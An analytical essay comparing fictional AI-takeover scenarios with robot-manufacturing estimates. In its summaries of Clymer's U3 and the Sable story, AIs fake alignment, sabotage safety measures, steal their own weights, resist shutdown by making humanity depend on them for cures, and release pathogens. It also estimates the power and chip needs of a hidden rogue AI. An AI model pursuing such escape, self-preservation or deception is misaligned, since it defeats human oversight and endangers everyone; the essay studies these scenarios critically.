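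The effect on speed may matter more than the effect on cost. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well but hadn't spread everywhere six years later. The speaker suspects that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, and that profits were modest. Binder accepts that technology takes time to spread but argues that this only delays the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will come in 2030 or 2050. That answer is fair for his purposes, but it doesn't work for AI 2027, where a three-year delay at the start would postpone everything the robots do.

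Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers would be able to do the remaining task, but few of them could if it were setting up a chip-making machine.

Workers and firms learn much of the skill in manufacturing through practice and never write it down. One commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs* thinks a superintelligence would need far less practice than people, because it could study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics and within a week produce a plan for converting factories. The commenter guesses that carrying out the plan would take six months and yield about a million robots a year, a twelfth of the rate in AI 2027.

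The companies' data may not contain what the AI needs. Davidson and Hadshar expect thinking jobs to be automated first, partly because documents and meeting notes record how people do them, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Their first stage could supply the missing data, since an AI watching millions of workers through cameras would soon see many skills that nobody has written down. But it would have to collect those recordings after the zones open, in the same months that production in AI 2027 climbs to a million robots a month.

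## Takeover by pathogen: Clymer's two-year scenario and the story of Sable

An AI that attacks people with disease needs few machines to do so, but it may lose the workers who run its power stations and make its chips. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 largely avoids this problem by releasing its pathogens only once robots can do the work. U3, in Joshua Clymer's scenario, and Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's, attack much earlier, while most industry still depends on people. U3 lets the human economy collapse and continues from bases it prepared in secret. Sable keeps most people alive at first so that they can run the economy until androids replace them.

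### U3's hidden bases

The Trajectory's interview with Clymer, *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, describes him as a safety researcher at Redwood Research who used to work at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do. His story, which he calls a nightmare rather than a prediction, starts in early 2025 and lasts about two years.

In the story, a company trains U3 by having AI repeatedly improve itself, and U3 soon automates the company's research. People worry that they can't read its thoughts, but competition between companies and countries pushes them to carry on. U3 pretends to cooperate while it develops goals of its own. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes over its makers' computers, sabotages their safety measures and spreads copies of itself to rival countries and rogue networks. It then uses fabricated intelligence reports to start a conventional war between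 major powers, and releases engineered diseases that cause societies around the world to collapse.

By this time U3 has hidden industrial bases ready and has recruited people to help it. It outpaces what remains of the world's governments and eventually confines the few survivors to managed environments. The AI-written abstract of Clymer's story doesn't give the number of bases, robots or collaborators, or describe what the bases produce.

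The bases have to be small enough to hide but large enough to outgrow governments. The war and the diseases make this easier, because U3 has to compete only with what is left of those governments. The leading state in Aschenbrenner's scenario needs billions of drones to overwhelm an intact rival, but U3 needs far fewer machines because it destroys its rivals' economies first.

Spreading copies to other countries protects U3 if one data centre fails, but not if the electricity fails everywhere. Sable, in the other story, first runs independently on 2,000 AI chips, which is a reasonable size to assume for U3 too. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use 2.8 megawatts. Diesel generators would burn about 6 million litres a year to supply this, or roughly 200 road tankers. About 20 hectares of solar panels with batteries could also supply it. An AI with human helpers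 could probably arrange either in advance without attracting much attention. A cluster of 200,000 chips would need 100 times as much power and would be very hard to hide.

Chips also wear out. If a tenth failed each year and nobody replaced them, 2,000 chips would fall to about 1,460 after three years and 700 after ten. U3's collaborators could salvage more from abandoned data centres, so a shortage needn't be urgent. U3 could therefore probably keep running for a few years with hidden bases and a modest number of people.

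Rebuilding industry is much harder. A base with a millionth of the world's industrial equipment would need 20 doublings to reach today's total. That would take 20 years at Binder's yearly doubling, a pace that a hidden base without its own mines, mills and machine makers would struggle to match. U3 would do better to restart abandoned factories. It would then need enough workers, human or robot, to repair them and reconnect them to power and materials, so the number of collaborators matters at least as much as the number of bases.

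### The people Sable can't do without

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes the Sable story. In the near future, the company Galvanic trains Sable and tests it overnight for 16 hours on 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. During the test, Sable concludes that it could achieve more if it escaped, and it steers its own later training so that the copies Galvanic releases will carry out its plan. The copies steal the file containing the model and install it on 2,000 unmonitored GPUs.

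The story has no calendar dates, but its intervals add up to about three years.

| Time since training | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | Sable gathers money and human helpers | A go-between puts advanced robots in a remote barn |
| About five months | Sable sabotages rival AI companies; the outbreak follows soon after | Sable has been promoting robots for laboratories |
| About a year | A tenth of humanity is dead, and resistance to automation has ended | Robotic manufacturing helps to produce cures |
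| About two years | The illness returns despite treatment | Factories begin making humanoid robots |
| About three years | A shrinking population works alongside androids | Sable becomes superintelligent and builds molecular machines |

Before the outbreak, Sable works mostly through people. It earns money as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video for job interviews. It bribes researchers, influences lobbyists, gives criminals sophisticated tools and befriends isolated people. SuperSummary doesn't give the number of robots in the barn or explain what they do there. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that Sable also builds automated robotics factories in this period, but he doesn't say how many.

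Alexander explains that Sable can't simply kill everyone because it wouldn't survive once the power failed and nobody maintained the data centres. It therefore looks for a way to weaken human control while preserving the infrastructure it depends on, and chooses a disease that lets it decide whom to save. People catch what seems to be a mild cold and develop cancer about a month later, and each patient needs a personal cure that only AI can design quickly enough.

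The need for cures gives humanity a strong reason to look after Sable's hardware. Every GPU in the world runs Sable-mini, a smaller version that Sable has secretly designed. Sable-mini takes an hour to propose a cure for one patient, and researchers halve this within a week. If one chip could treat one patient at a time, ten million chips would need about 34 days to treat everyone in the world at the original speed, or 17 at the faster one. Because the illness comes back, treatment has to continue indefinitely. People would protect data centres and power lines as carefully as hospitals, and anyone who wanted to switch Sable off would have to accept the deaths of patients waiting for treatment.

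This solves the hardware problem better than hidden bases do, because the existing power grid and chip industry keep running. Sable also needs them more than U3 might. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes made for a video version, quotes the book's explanation that Sable performs better the more machines it runs on. The 2,000 GPUs it first steals are a hundredth of the number it had on the night of the test. If the world's data centres failed, Sable would become less capable just when it had to rebuild them.

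The video leaves out this feature and has Sable run as many separate copies, partly to make it more like current AI. If a data centre failed, Sable would lose some copies and the rest would be as capable as before, though it would still need people to keep the remaining chips running. The video's makers argue that more capable versions of existing systems might be dangerous enough without a major change in how they work. This partly answers Alexander's complaint that the story relies on an unexplained new technique.

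Sable's plan also depends on people with the right skills surviving. A tenth of humanity dies in the first six months, and the dead presumably include many electricians, chip engineers and power-station operators. Sable can favour such people when it designs cures, but it has to avoid a noticeable pattern, and it can't save those who die before a cure is ready. It has also introduced subtle flaws into chip manufacturing to slow its rivals, and these could cause trouble later, when Sable needs new chips from the same industry.

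### How many androids it would take

In the story, deaths leave so many jobs empty that people stop resisting automation. About 18 months after the outbreak, factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead workers, and more robots appear as more people die. SuperSummary doesn't give a production rate or the number of robots or factories, so no derivation or historical comparison supports the build-up.

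The tenth of humanity that dies is about 820 million people, of whom perhaps 370 million would have had jobs. At AI 2027's 12 million robots a year, replacing those workers one for one would take about 30 years. By the end of the story's third year, factories working at that rate would have made one robot for every 30 workers lost in the first six months alone, even if all the robots were humanoids. Todd's billion robots a year would be enough, but converting the car plants might take years.

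Sable needs to replace only some human workers. Fewer people would be left to buy cars or eat in restaurants, and Sable cares mainly about electricity, chips and data centres. If these industries needed 20 million workers, robot production at AI 2027's rate could replace them in 20 months, or sooner if each robot worked day and night. Their suppliers would need workers too. Still, tens of millions of androids working there would help Sable far more than hundreds of millions spread across the whole economy.

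The disease raises demand for robots, because every employer suddenly needs workers, but it also makes robots harder to produce. Carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, during a pandemic that killed well under 1 per cent of people. Sable's disease kills a tenth of the world in six months and keeps returning, so robot factories would be short of parts and skilled staff when they most needed to expand. Sable could offset some of this by directing the remaining workers, as the AIs do in AI 2027. Unlike those AIs, it has to do so before it becomes superintelligent, because the androids in this story come about a year before superintelligence.

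Alexander thinks the disease is unnecessary. In AI 2027, people gradually hand the economy to AI because it makes economic sense, and he expects venture capitalists to compete to build automated factories. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares added the hacking and the plague because they are still answering critics from 2005, who thought people would be too careful to give an AI so much control. If he is right, Sable could wait for companies to build its androids and lose no workers in the meantime.

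Waiting would also be risky, because a peaceful build-up over many years would give a competing AI time to catch up. Some of the rivals Sable worries about are in military laboratories whose networks it can't reach. The plague slows its rivals directly, since many of the first to die are AI researchers who attended a conference in San Francisco. Whether Sable should attack or wait therefore depends on how close its rivals are to catching up, and it has little way of knowing this about the military laboratories.

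In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) finds it implausible that a terrible plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He also treats the obstacles in the story as possible defences. Companies could guard their models better, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI systems could watch more powerful ones for signs of malice.

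Kraus's objection is strongest before the outbreak, when discovery could stop the plan. Afterwards, people who suspected Sable might still depend on it for cures. They could try to switch to another AI, but Sable has already sabotaged the main rival companies. Suspicion would be a greater threat to the plan for android factories, because governments could keep using Sable for medicine while refusing to let it run robots. The story requires people to trust Sable with factories too, and a labour shortage gives them a reason to do so only while they believe Sable didn't cause the plague.

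Several arguments that a superintelligence would easily win leave out its dependence on people. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds the takeover believable because parents can easily see through a five-year-old's schemes. Kraus quotes the book's comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. But parents don't rely on their children to keep the electricity on, and a modern military brings its own fuel and ammunition. These comparisons give good reason to expect Sable to outwit people, but they don't help explain how it could manage without them.

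### A week to build molecular machines

Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns enough about its own workings to improve itself without changing its goals. It quickly becomes superintelligent and regards robots and nuclear reactors as primitive. In about a week it develops tiny factories that work like ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, but build with stronger materials. It then makes self-replicating molecular machines from common elements in the air, which may double in number as often as once an hour.

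At that rate, one gram of machines would become a billion tonnes in about 50 hours, given enough materials and energy. The number of androids would hardly matter, because two days of molecular growth would produce more than they could build in years. They would only have to keep the power on until the first molecular machines worked. In his summary, Alexander writes that Sable stops needing people once it has either enough automated factories and androids or working nanotechnology, but he doesn't specify which comes first.

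The superintelligence then probably kills the remaining people deliberately, although they might die as a side effect of its growth. It builds so many fusion reactors that getting rid of heat becomes the main limit, and it boils the oceans to cool the reactors. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. They list a toxin among its speculative technologies and suggest that insect-sized drones could deliver it. They write that such drones already exist and that a superintelligence could probably make them much smaller.

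That physics may allow a technology doesn't settle how long it would take to develop. Kraus reports the book's argument that biochemistry could advance quickly because a superintelligence would rely on simulations, get more out of existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. He accepts that this could speed up research a great deal but doubts that self-replicating factories would be easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, Collier objects that the story depends on AI improving very suddenly, and that the book barely introduces this idea and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on such sudden improvement.

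The missing robot figures matter only if this last step takes a long time. If it takes a week, the androids and surviving workers only have to keep existing machines running. Over ten years, Sable would need new chips, new transformers and replacements for the androids themselves, while the people who know how to make them keep dying. It would then need enough androids to run whole supply chains, and the story would be convincing only if it gave a production rate.

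Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that even a few plausible choices make any particular path very unlikely. They are confident about the outcome because they think many paths lead to it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they set the story in the near future because that is easier to write about, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They encourage unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and expect most such stories to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

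For most of the story, though, Sable can't yet maintain its own power supply, so an AI with that limitation isn't unrealistically powerless. A reader could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares write about Sable's intelligence and still think it would depend on people for decades. To show that all the paths end in the same place, they need a reason to expect robots or molecular machines to end this dependence.

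*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* also describes a version with no androids. It says that the story's especially slow and comprehensible path was a choice, and that Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have gone straight from the overnight test to the superintelligence of the last chapter. In that version, Sable would still have human workers and a functioning power grid when it began its molecular research, so it could keep its hardware running. But it would have to make its first molecular machines with human laboratories and equipment before anyone decided to switch it off.

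## Longer scenarios: A History of the Future, A 2032 Takeoff Story and Android Dreams

U3 and Sable attack while robots are still rare, but in three other scenarios robots have much longer to spread. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future*, from early 2025, runs to 2040 and a little beyond. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, dated 6 November 2025, superintelligence arrives in 2033 in one branch and 2035 in the other. *Android Dreams*, which came out on 13 November, extends to 2045.

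Of the three, only *A 2032 Takeoff Story* clearly contains an AI takeover, and only in one of its branches. In L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future*, the AI systems stay obedient. *Android Dreams* is mainly about who owns the robots, and its epigraph locates the danger in robots that "obey perfectly". These two are still useful for comparison because neither plot needs a robot army, so there was no story reason to make one arrive on time.

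| Year | *A History of the Future* | *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | *Android Dreams* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots | About 10,000 household robots in San Francisco, 100,000 in China | – |
| 2030 | – | – | One American company has over 100,000 robots at work |
| 2031 | OpenAI reaches a rate of a million a year | – | – |
| 2032 | – | 200 million robots in China, 40 million in the United States | – |
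| 2033 | Manufacturers ship 40 million humanoids | – | – |
| 2035 | Robots do the work of about a billion people | Nearly a billion robots in China | – |
| 2040 | Robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people | – | – |
| 2045 | – | – | More robots than people |

### A History of the Future: slow robots, then trillions

In L Rudolf L's story, AI systems are far better than people at mathematics and coding by 2030, but robots lag behind. Robots learn how to move using data collected in real homes and factories, and AI can only partly speed up the collection. OpenAI turns to robotics in 2028, after finding that artificial general intelligence has not made it dominant. It competes with Tesla's Optimus and several start-ups. In 2029 it sells several hundred thousand household humanoids at about the price of a cheap car, but delivers only about 15,000 that year.

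Robots become useful for general manual work around 2034. By then they can in principle do all construction, farm work, plumbing, machinery repair and electrical utility work, and the main limits are energy, materials, land and regulation. China starts with a lead in industrial robots but loses it when the American boom comes slightly earlier. Europe is a few years behind both.

L Rudolf L says that robot-making capacity grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s, but he doesn't explain why he chose that rate. At that rate, 2.5 million humanoids in 2031 would become his figure of 40 million in 2033. Bank of America, according to Fortune (2026), expects manufacturers to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030. Growth at the bank's rate would bring that to 2.2 million in 2031, close to L Rudolf L's starting point, but to fewer than 8 million in 2033.

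From 2033 the story measures robot labour by the number of human workers it would take to match it, instead of counting robots. Each robot equals two workers because it works longer hours. The total reaches about a billion workers in 2035 and 3 billion in 2036, then rises each year to 15 billion, 90 billion, 600 billion and 4.5 trillion in 2040. Over those last four years the doubling time falls from about five months to four. L Rudolf L gives no derivation for this either, though a learning curve would produce gradual acceleration.

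The 2040 figure at least fits the rest of the story. If each robot still does the work of two people, 4.5 trillion workers' worth of labour needs about 2.25 trillion robots. At Todd's 300 watts each, they would use more than thirty times the energy the world uses now. Supplying it would take around 13 million square kilometres of solar panels in desert sun, about one and a half times the area of the Sahara. In the story, machines have taken over the Sahara, the Australian outback, Antarctica and Xinjiang, so they have roughly enough room.

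The armed forces get a large share of the machines. By 2034 the American military can field hundreds of millions of small drones and millions of robot soldiers. It also has a working defence, designed by AI around 2030, against intercontinental missiles. In 2036 an American president overthrows the government of Venezuela with almost no effort. A year later, the United States and China fire high-speed projectiles at each other's uninhabited factories on Mars, and AI diplomats settle the dispute before the projectiles arrive.

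Dictators benefit most, because cheap military drones and constant surveillance remove any threat of revolt. North Korea's rulers let much of the population starve because they no longer need it. Aschenbrenner described the same danger.

The story still ends with people having little control. AI systems make practically all the decisions, and L Rudolf L doubts that anyone could dismantle the AI bureaucracies that hold some societies together. The loss of control is probably irreversible, as in an AI takeover, but the AIs carry out their instructions rather than seize power, and people hand over decisions to avoid falling behind rivals who already have.

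That outcome depends on researchers solving alignment, an assumption unrelated to robots. A remark from Astral Codex Ten, reprinted on the wiki page *L Rudolf L*, notes this assumption and calls the scenario an "extremely slow takeoff". In the story, researchers learn by 2027 how to train a model so that it accepts later changes to its goals. L Rudolf L also thinks a rogue AI would struggle in a world full of capable competitors, at least in the late 2020s.

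One commenter objected that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. The commenter expected the robot economy to be growing as fast as grass within a year or two, whereas L Rudolf L seemed to expect it to double about once a year for decades. (His figures for the late 2030s show faster growth than that.) He replied that AI keeps improving in the story, but extra intelligence stops mattering because other things now limit growth. He and the commenter disagree about how much a superintelligence could speed up mining, building and testing. Critics of AI 2027 dispute its answer to the same question, which a scenario can't settle.

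### A 2032 Takeoff Story: where China's 200 million robots come from

Robots in the 2032 story improve through five levels, from factory arms that repeat a fixed motion (level 0) to machines that can do delicate work by feel, such as plumbing (level 4). The scale matches one from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. In 2025, SemiAnalysis considered level 4 to be still in research. By early 2032 in the story, most robots are at level 3, which covers low-skilled manual work, and construction is one of their main uses. A few do skilled work where mistakes don't matter much, and about a tenth of all robots are in homes.

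The robot subplot as a whole is based on what romeo called vibes, but the figure of 200 million robots in China comes with a short calculation. In 2024 China had about 2 million industrial robots worth around $20,000 each, or $40 billion in total. In the scenario, it has $400 billion worth in 2032 at $2,000 each, or 200 million robots. The United States has spent the same amount but pays $10,000 per robot, so it has 40 million. China is making another 100 million a year.

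The division is correct, but romeo doesn't defend either the tenfold rise in value or the tenfold fall in price. Robots would have to become about 29 per cent cheaper with each doubling of the stock for the price to fall that far while the stock grows a hundredfold. Todd's middle estimate was 20 per cent, and at that rate $400 billion would buy about 60 million robots at $6,700 each, less than a third of the story's 200 million. The story's total is optimistic but not absurd, since costs in other industries have fallen by up to 40 per cent per doubling.

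The figure of 200 million robots is also rough. The passage opens by claiming that China almost has more robots than the United States has people, but the American population is about 340 million. In notes added after writing the draft, romeo changes China's lead in robots from five times to between four and ten times. He also drops the idea behind the robot boom, that robots would learn mainly in worlds generated by video models. He now thinks they will more likely learn from hand-built simulations, from people who wear cameras and sensors as they work, or from warehouses full of robots practising tasks.

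Superintelligence comes five to eight years later than in AI 2027, but robot production still grows quickly. Chinese production rises from 300,000 a year in 2024 to 100 million in 2032, doubling about every eleven and a half months. If it grew smoothly, it would pass 12 million a year in early 2029, only a few months after AI 2027's factories reach that rate. Many of the Chinese robots would be simpler than those in AI 2027, but they would have been built without a superintelligence's help.

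### The two branches

The story splits into branches in January 2033, when AI has fully automated coding at the leading companies. China has about five times as many robots as the United States but less computing power. The branches differ in how quickly AI improves from there.

In the fast branch, an American company's AI invents methods that learn from about a thousand times less data. The company has evidence that this AI is misaligned, so it keeps the AI away from the training of its successor, Brain-Like-1, and spends about two months working out how to make the successor love humans. By the end of the summer, Brain-Like-1 is superintelligent. China's lead in robots makes no difference, because eight months is too short to build chip factories with the robots and use the chips to develop better AI.

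Brain-Like-1 does love people, much as a child loves toys. It ends death and transforms the Earth, then loses interest and sends self-replicating probes into space. About a century later, its values have drifted so far that it converts the solar system, including Earth, into machinery for its own satisfaction. The story has no robot army because Brain-Like-1 has nobody to fight. The company releases it to the public, and people are glad to have it.

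Kokotajlo didn't find the boredom explanation convincing, and romeo includes his alternative. In this version, the AI would live through a subjective century of civilisation in less than a year, and its values would change along the way, as people's do. Partway through, it would realise that humans would hate the result and choose not to tell them. This is a better explanation and needs no more robots than the original, but it depends on the AI already running large parts of society by the time it keeps the secret.

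In the slow branch, AIs learn on the job, so progress requires wide deployment, and superintelligence is about 18 months away at the start. China's robots have time to help build chip factories and work in them, and Chinese output of AI chips doubles every year while Western output grows by 60 per cent. By 2034 China is ahead. Each side sabotages the other, China blockades Taiwan, and the United States attacks Chinese data centres from inside China with smuggled drones and military robots. China gets superintelligence in June 2035, with the United States four months behind.

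Judging by the prices in this branch, robots do not seem to be the main reason for China's lead. American companies spend two to three times as much on AI chips, but pay $2,500 for computing power that costs Chinese companies $500. Manufacturing accounts for only $1,000 of the American price, and the rest is suppliers' profit. Without that profit, the Americans would get at least as much computing power as China, and perhaps 50% more. Robots may still explain why China can expand its factories so fast, but a government could cancel much of China's advantage by forcing chip suppliers to sell at cost.

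Once China's superintelligence controls the country's robots, everything from computing power to drones doubles about once a month. At that rate, a fivefold head start in robots equals a little over two months of growth, while the four-month lead in AI allows four doublings, or a factor of 16. So even in the branch where robots matter most, they matter more before superintelligence, when they help build chip factories, than in the final build-up.

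The story is unclear about how much fighting the robots do. Its opening summary describes a war of drones and robots that China wins by expanding its industry faster. In the full text, the United States threatens open strikes but surrenders after seeing that China can now shoot down intercontinental missiles. Either way, China's leaders stay in charge of their AI and let other countries keep their land.

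In a footnote, romeo explains that China is paired with controlled AI because of the speed of AI progress, not because China is better at controlling AI. Fast progress favours the country with more computing power and leaves little time to make the AI safe, while slow progress gives the other country time to catch up using robots and allows more time to work on control.

### Android Dreams: cheap arms first, humanoids later

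The plot of *Android Dreams*, in which the firms have invented names, depends on how robots get their training data. Waytek, an American start-up, has people operate robots by remote control and trains an AI to copy them. In 2026 its robots start sorting packages at 80 per cent of human performance, and later they fold laundry and prepare simple food. The method works for narrow jobs but takes months for each one.

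A second company, Noumena, trains its humanoids on video of people at work. This takes only two to four cameras at $75 each, compared with $40,000 for a remote-control rig or $5,000 for a wearable frame that records a worker's movements. The humanoids move into manufacturing and farming, then mining and construction, but they still need new data for each job. General manual work requires what the writer calls embodied general intelligence (EGI), an AI that can arrive somewhere new and do most physical tasks about as well as an average person. The writer's announcement of the essay, reprinted in *Future of Robotics Predictions*, puts EGI in 2031 and has robots starting to outnumber people in 2045.

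Few of the production figures are exact. By 2030 Waytek has more than 100,000 robots and earns about $10 billion a year, or at most about $100,000 per robot. A robot that worked three shifts at an American manual worker's pay of $40,000 would earn $120,000, so Waytek's figure is possible if the robots rarely stop and customers get only a small discount. Unioak, a Chinese company, makes thousands of humanoids a week around 2030, and after EGI Chinese companies together make millions a week. The scenario doesn't show how the industry gets from thousands to millions.

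The rate would have to keep rising after that. The world will probably have about 9.5 billion people in 2045. Two million robots a week is about 100 million a year, which matches Chinese output in the 2032 story, but ten years at that rate would produce only a billion. For robots to outnumber people by 2045, factories would need to average around 18 million a week over the preceding decade. The writer expects robots that build robots to provide this growth, but not until 2035 to 2040, because organisation, factory design and raw materials will limit it before then.

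Actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints, make up 30 to 50 per cent of a robot's cost, and human labour is about 60 per cent of the cost of making them. The American government therefore pays to automate actuator factories, hoping to catch up with China. On these figures, automation alone wouldn't close the gap. Chinese actuators cost roughly a twentieth as much as American ones, so even with free labour the American ones would be about eight times as expensive. It therefore makes sense that most of the world's robots come from China in the story, despite American subsidies.

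Military robots get little attention. After EGI, humanoid makers offer "agile combat models" alongside service robots, but the scenario doesn't say how many. Before EGI, the American government worries about backdoors in Chinese hardware, since millions of Chinese robots working in American warehouses and factories could become a threat without anyone sending an army. An AI that seized control of these robots would have the same access, though the scenario presents the danger as coming from Beijing.

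### Whether slower robots change the takeover

All three scenarios change AI 2027's plot rather than just delaying it until enough robots exist. *A History of the Future* replaces the takeover with a gradual loss of influence, and *Android Dreams* replaces it with a contest between countries. In the fast branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the takeover still happens, but without an attack.

L Rudolf L also assumes that people can control the goals of AI systems, which is enough to rule out a takeover however many robots there are, so these changes can't be credited to the slower robots. If he had assumed the opposite, AI systems that people couldn't control would be running an American military with hundreds of millions of drones by 2034, about the time when robots could also repair machinery and keep the electricity on. An AI trying to kill everyone and survive would have to wait until roughly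 then, about four years later than in AI 2027, and would by then have far more machines than it needed.

A 2032 Takeoff Story allows a cleaner comparison because its branches begin with the same robots in the same countries and differ in how fast AI improves. The AI escapes human control in the fast branch, where robots hardly feature, but stays under control in the slow one, which has nearly a billion robots. On romeo's assumptions, robots help determine which country wins, but whether people stay in charge depends on the time available for alignment work.

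Slow robot production would delay a takeover only if the AI couldn't rely on people. Brain-Like-1 can, because people welcome it and would presumably keep running its power stations and chip factories for as long as it needed them. It could take control in 2033 even without America's 40 million robots, and build the robots it needs later.

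## The scenario figures against robot production as it stands

Most of these scenarios appeared before anyone had worked out in detail what limits the output of robot factories. In April 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI published an estimate that covers current production, past industrial booms, factories and parts. They suppose that within a few years robots can do most manual work, so buyers want as many as factories can make. This demand shock, a sudden large rise in demand, would make manufacturers expand as fast as they can.

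Denain and Rivière extend current growth trends and speed them up by as much as earlier shocks sped up the production of planes, tanks and other goods. They then check the results against the time it takes to build factories and the world's supply of components. They assume that ordinary people manage and staff everything. Two of AI 2027's writers helped them, Kokotajlo with feedback and Romeo Dean with ideas for the part on components, so the test is not fully independent of the scenario.

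### What counts as a robot

The table compares AI 2027's 12 million robots a year with Epoch AI's estimates of what the world built in 2025.

| Kind of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022–2025 | 12 million as a multiple of 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 750 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 150 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 21 |
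| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years | 0.75 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years | 0.36 |

AI 2027's figure of twelve million is about 18 times the combined output of humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, but only a quarter of the output of all five kinds. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which would be no use for building a factory. Whether the figure is modest or extreme therefore depends on which machines it includes.

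The scenario doesn't give the share of each kind of robot. Vehicles would be the easiest way to reach the total, since a driverless car is built mostly like an ordinary one. If half of the robots were vehicles, factories would have to make 6 million a year, about 7 per cent of the world's present car output, and existing car plants would need little conversion. Humanoids are the hardest case, so the rest of the test is mostly based on all 12 million being humanoids, followed by a look at how much a mixture would help.

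The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future production. Production started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because the robots couldn't do much useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, since companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, a figure they call much more speculative than those for the other robots.

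### Growth during earlier shocks

To see how much a shock might speed up growth, Denain and Rivière compare how fast annual production grew before and after several past shocks. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles in a year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
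| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to make about 200,000 humanoids a year, with output doubling every nine months. Three years of growth at the higher rates would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

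The end of 2027 is also when superintelligence arrives in AI 2027's race ending, so the two timelines match closely. From the same 200,000 humanoids a year, the scenario's factories would have to increase output 60-fold by the end of 2028. Production of synthetic rubber, the fastest case in the table, grew less than fivefold in a year, and the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing.

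However, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a conversion about five times faster than the wartime one. Growing 60-fold in a year would compress about four years of wartime fighter-plane growth, or a little under three years of tank growth, into a single year. The race ending therefore stays within their claimed speedup even if every robot is a humanoid. If the robots were a mixture of humanoids, quadrupeds and arms, output would have to rise only about ninefold, which is equivalent to two years of fighter-plane growth.

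In the slowdown ending, the factories have four or five months from the announcement of the special economic zones, and a 60-fold rise in that time would need growth about 7 to 12 times faster than in the war.

War production is an imperfect guide, because robot production could grow faster or slower. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than tanks were, which might draw in more money and effort. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. The wartime growth rates are also evidence only that output of other goods once rose that fast, and robot makers might run short of something that tank makers didn't need.

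### Factory space and retooling time

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI puts the fastest realistic time for building a new robot factory at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant saves the most time in the West, where it can take six to ten months. Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric cars.

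Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the space needed on RoboFab, the American factory where Agility Robotics makes humanoids. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of the target, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so on these figures a converted plant would produce roughly one humanoid for each car it used to make.

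This supports the first step of AI 2027's calculation. At 12 million cars a year, American car plants would have about 120 million square feet of assembly space. A tenth of that space would be enough to make about 90,000 humanoids a month, close to the scenario's 100,000. Making a million a month would take 133 million square feet, slightly more than the assembly space of all American car plants, or 44 factories the size of Ford's in Louisville.

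The time needed for retooling makes the scenario's dates less plausible. OpenBrain starts buying plants in February 2028, so a conversion of six to ten months would deliver the first robots between August and December, after the middle of the year, when output is projected to reach a million robots a month. In the race ending, the zones open in mid-2028 and reach that rate by December, which leaves just enough time for the quickest conversions and almost none to increase production afterwards.

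Finding workers is a smaller problem. Scaled up, Denain and Rivière's figures imply that it would take about 50,000 people to build factories for 12 million humanoids a year, and up to 150,000 to run those factories. RoboFab's planned staffing, 500 people for its small floor, would imply closer to 950,000. Even that seems manageable, given the zones' high pay.

### Reducers and other parts

According to Epoch AI, the scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers carry the load in joints such as the hips, cycloidal ones are common in the elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit into the wrists and fingers.

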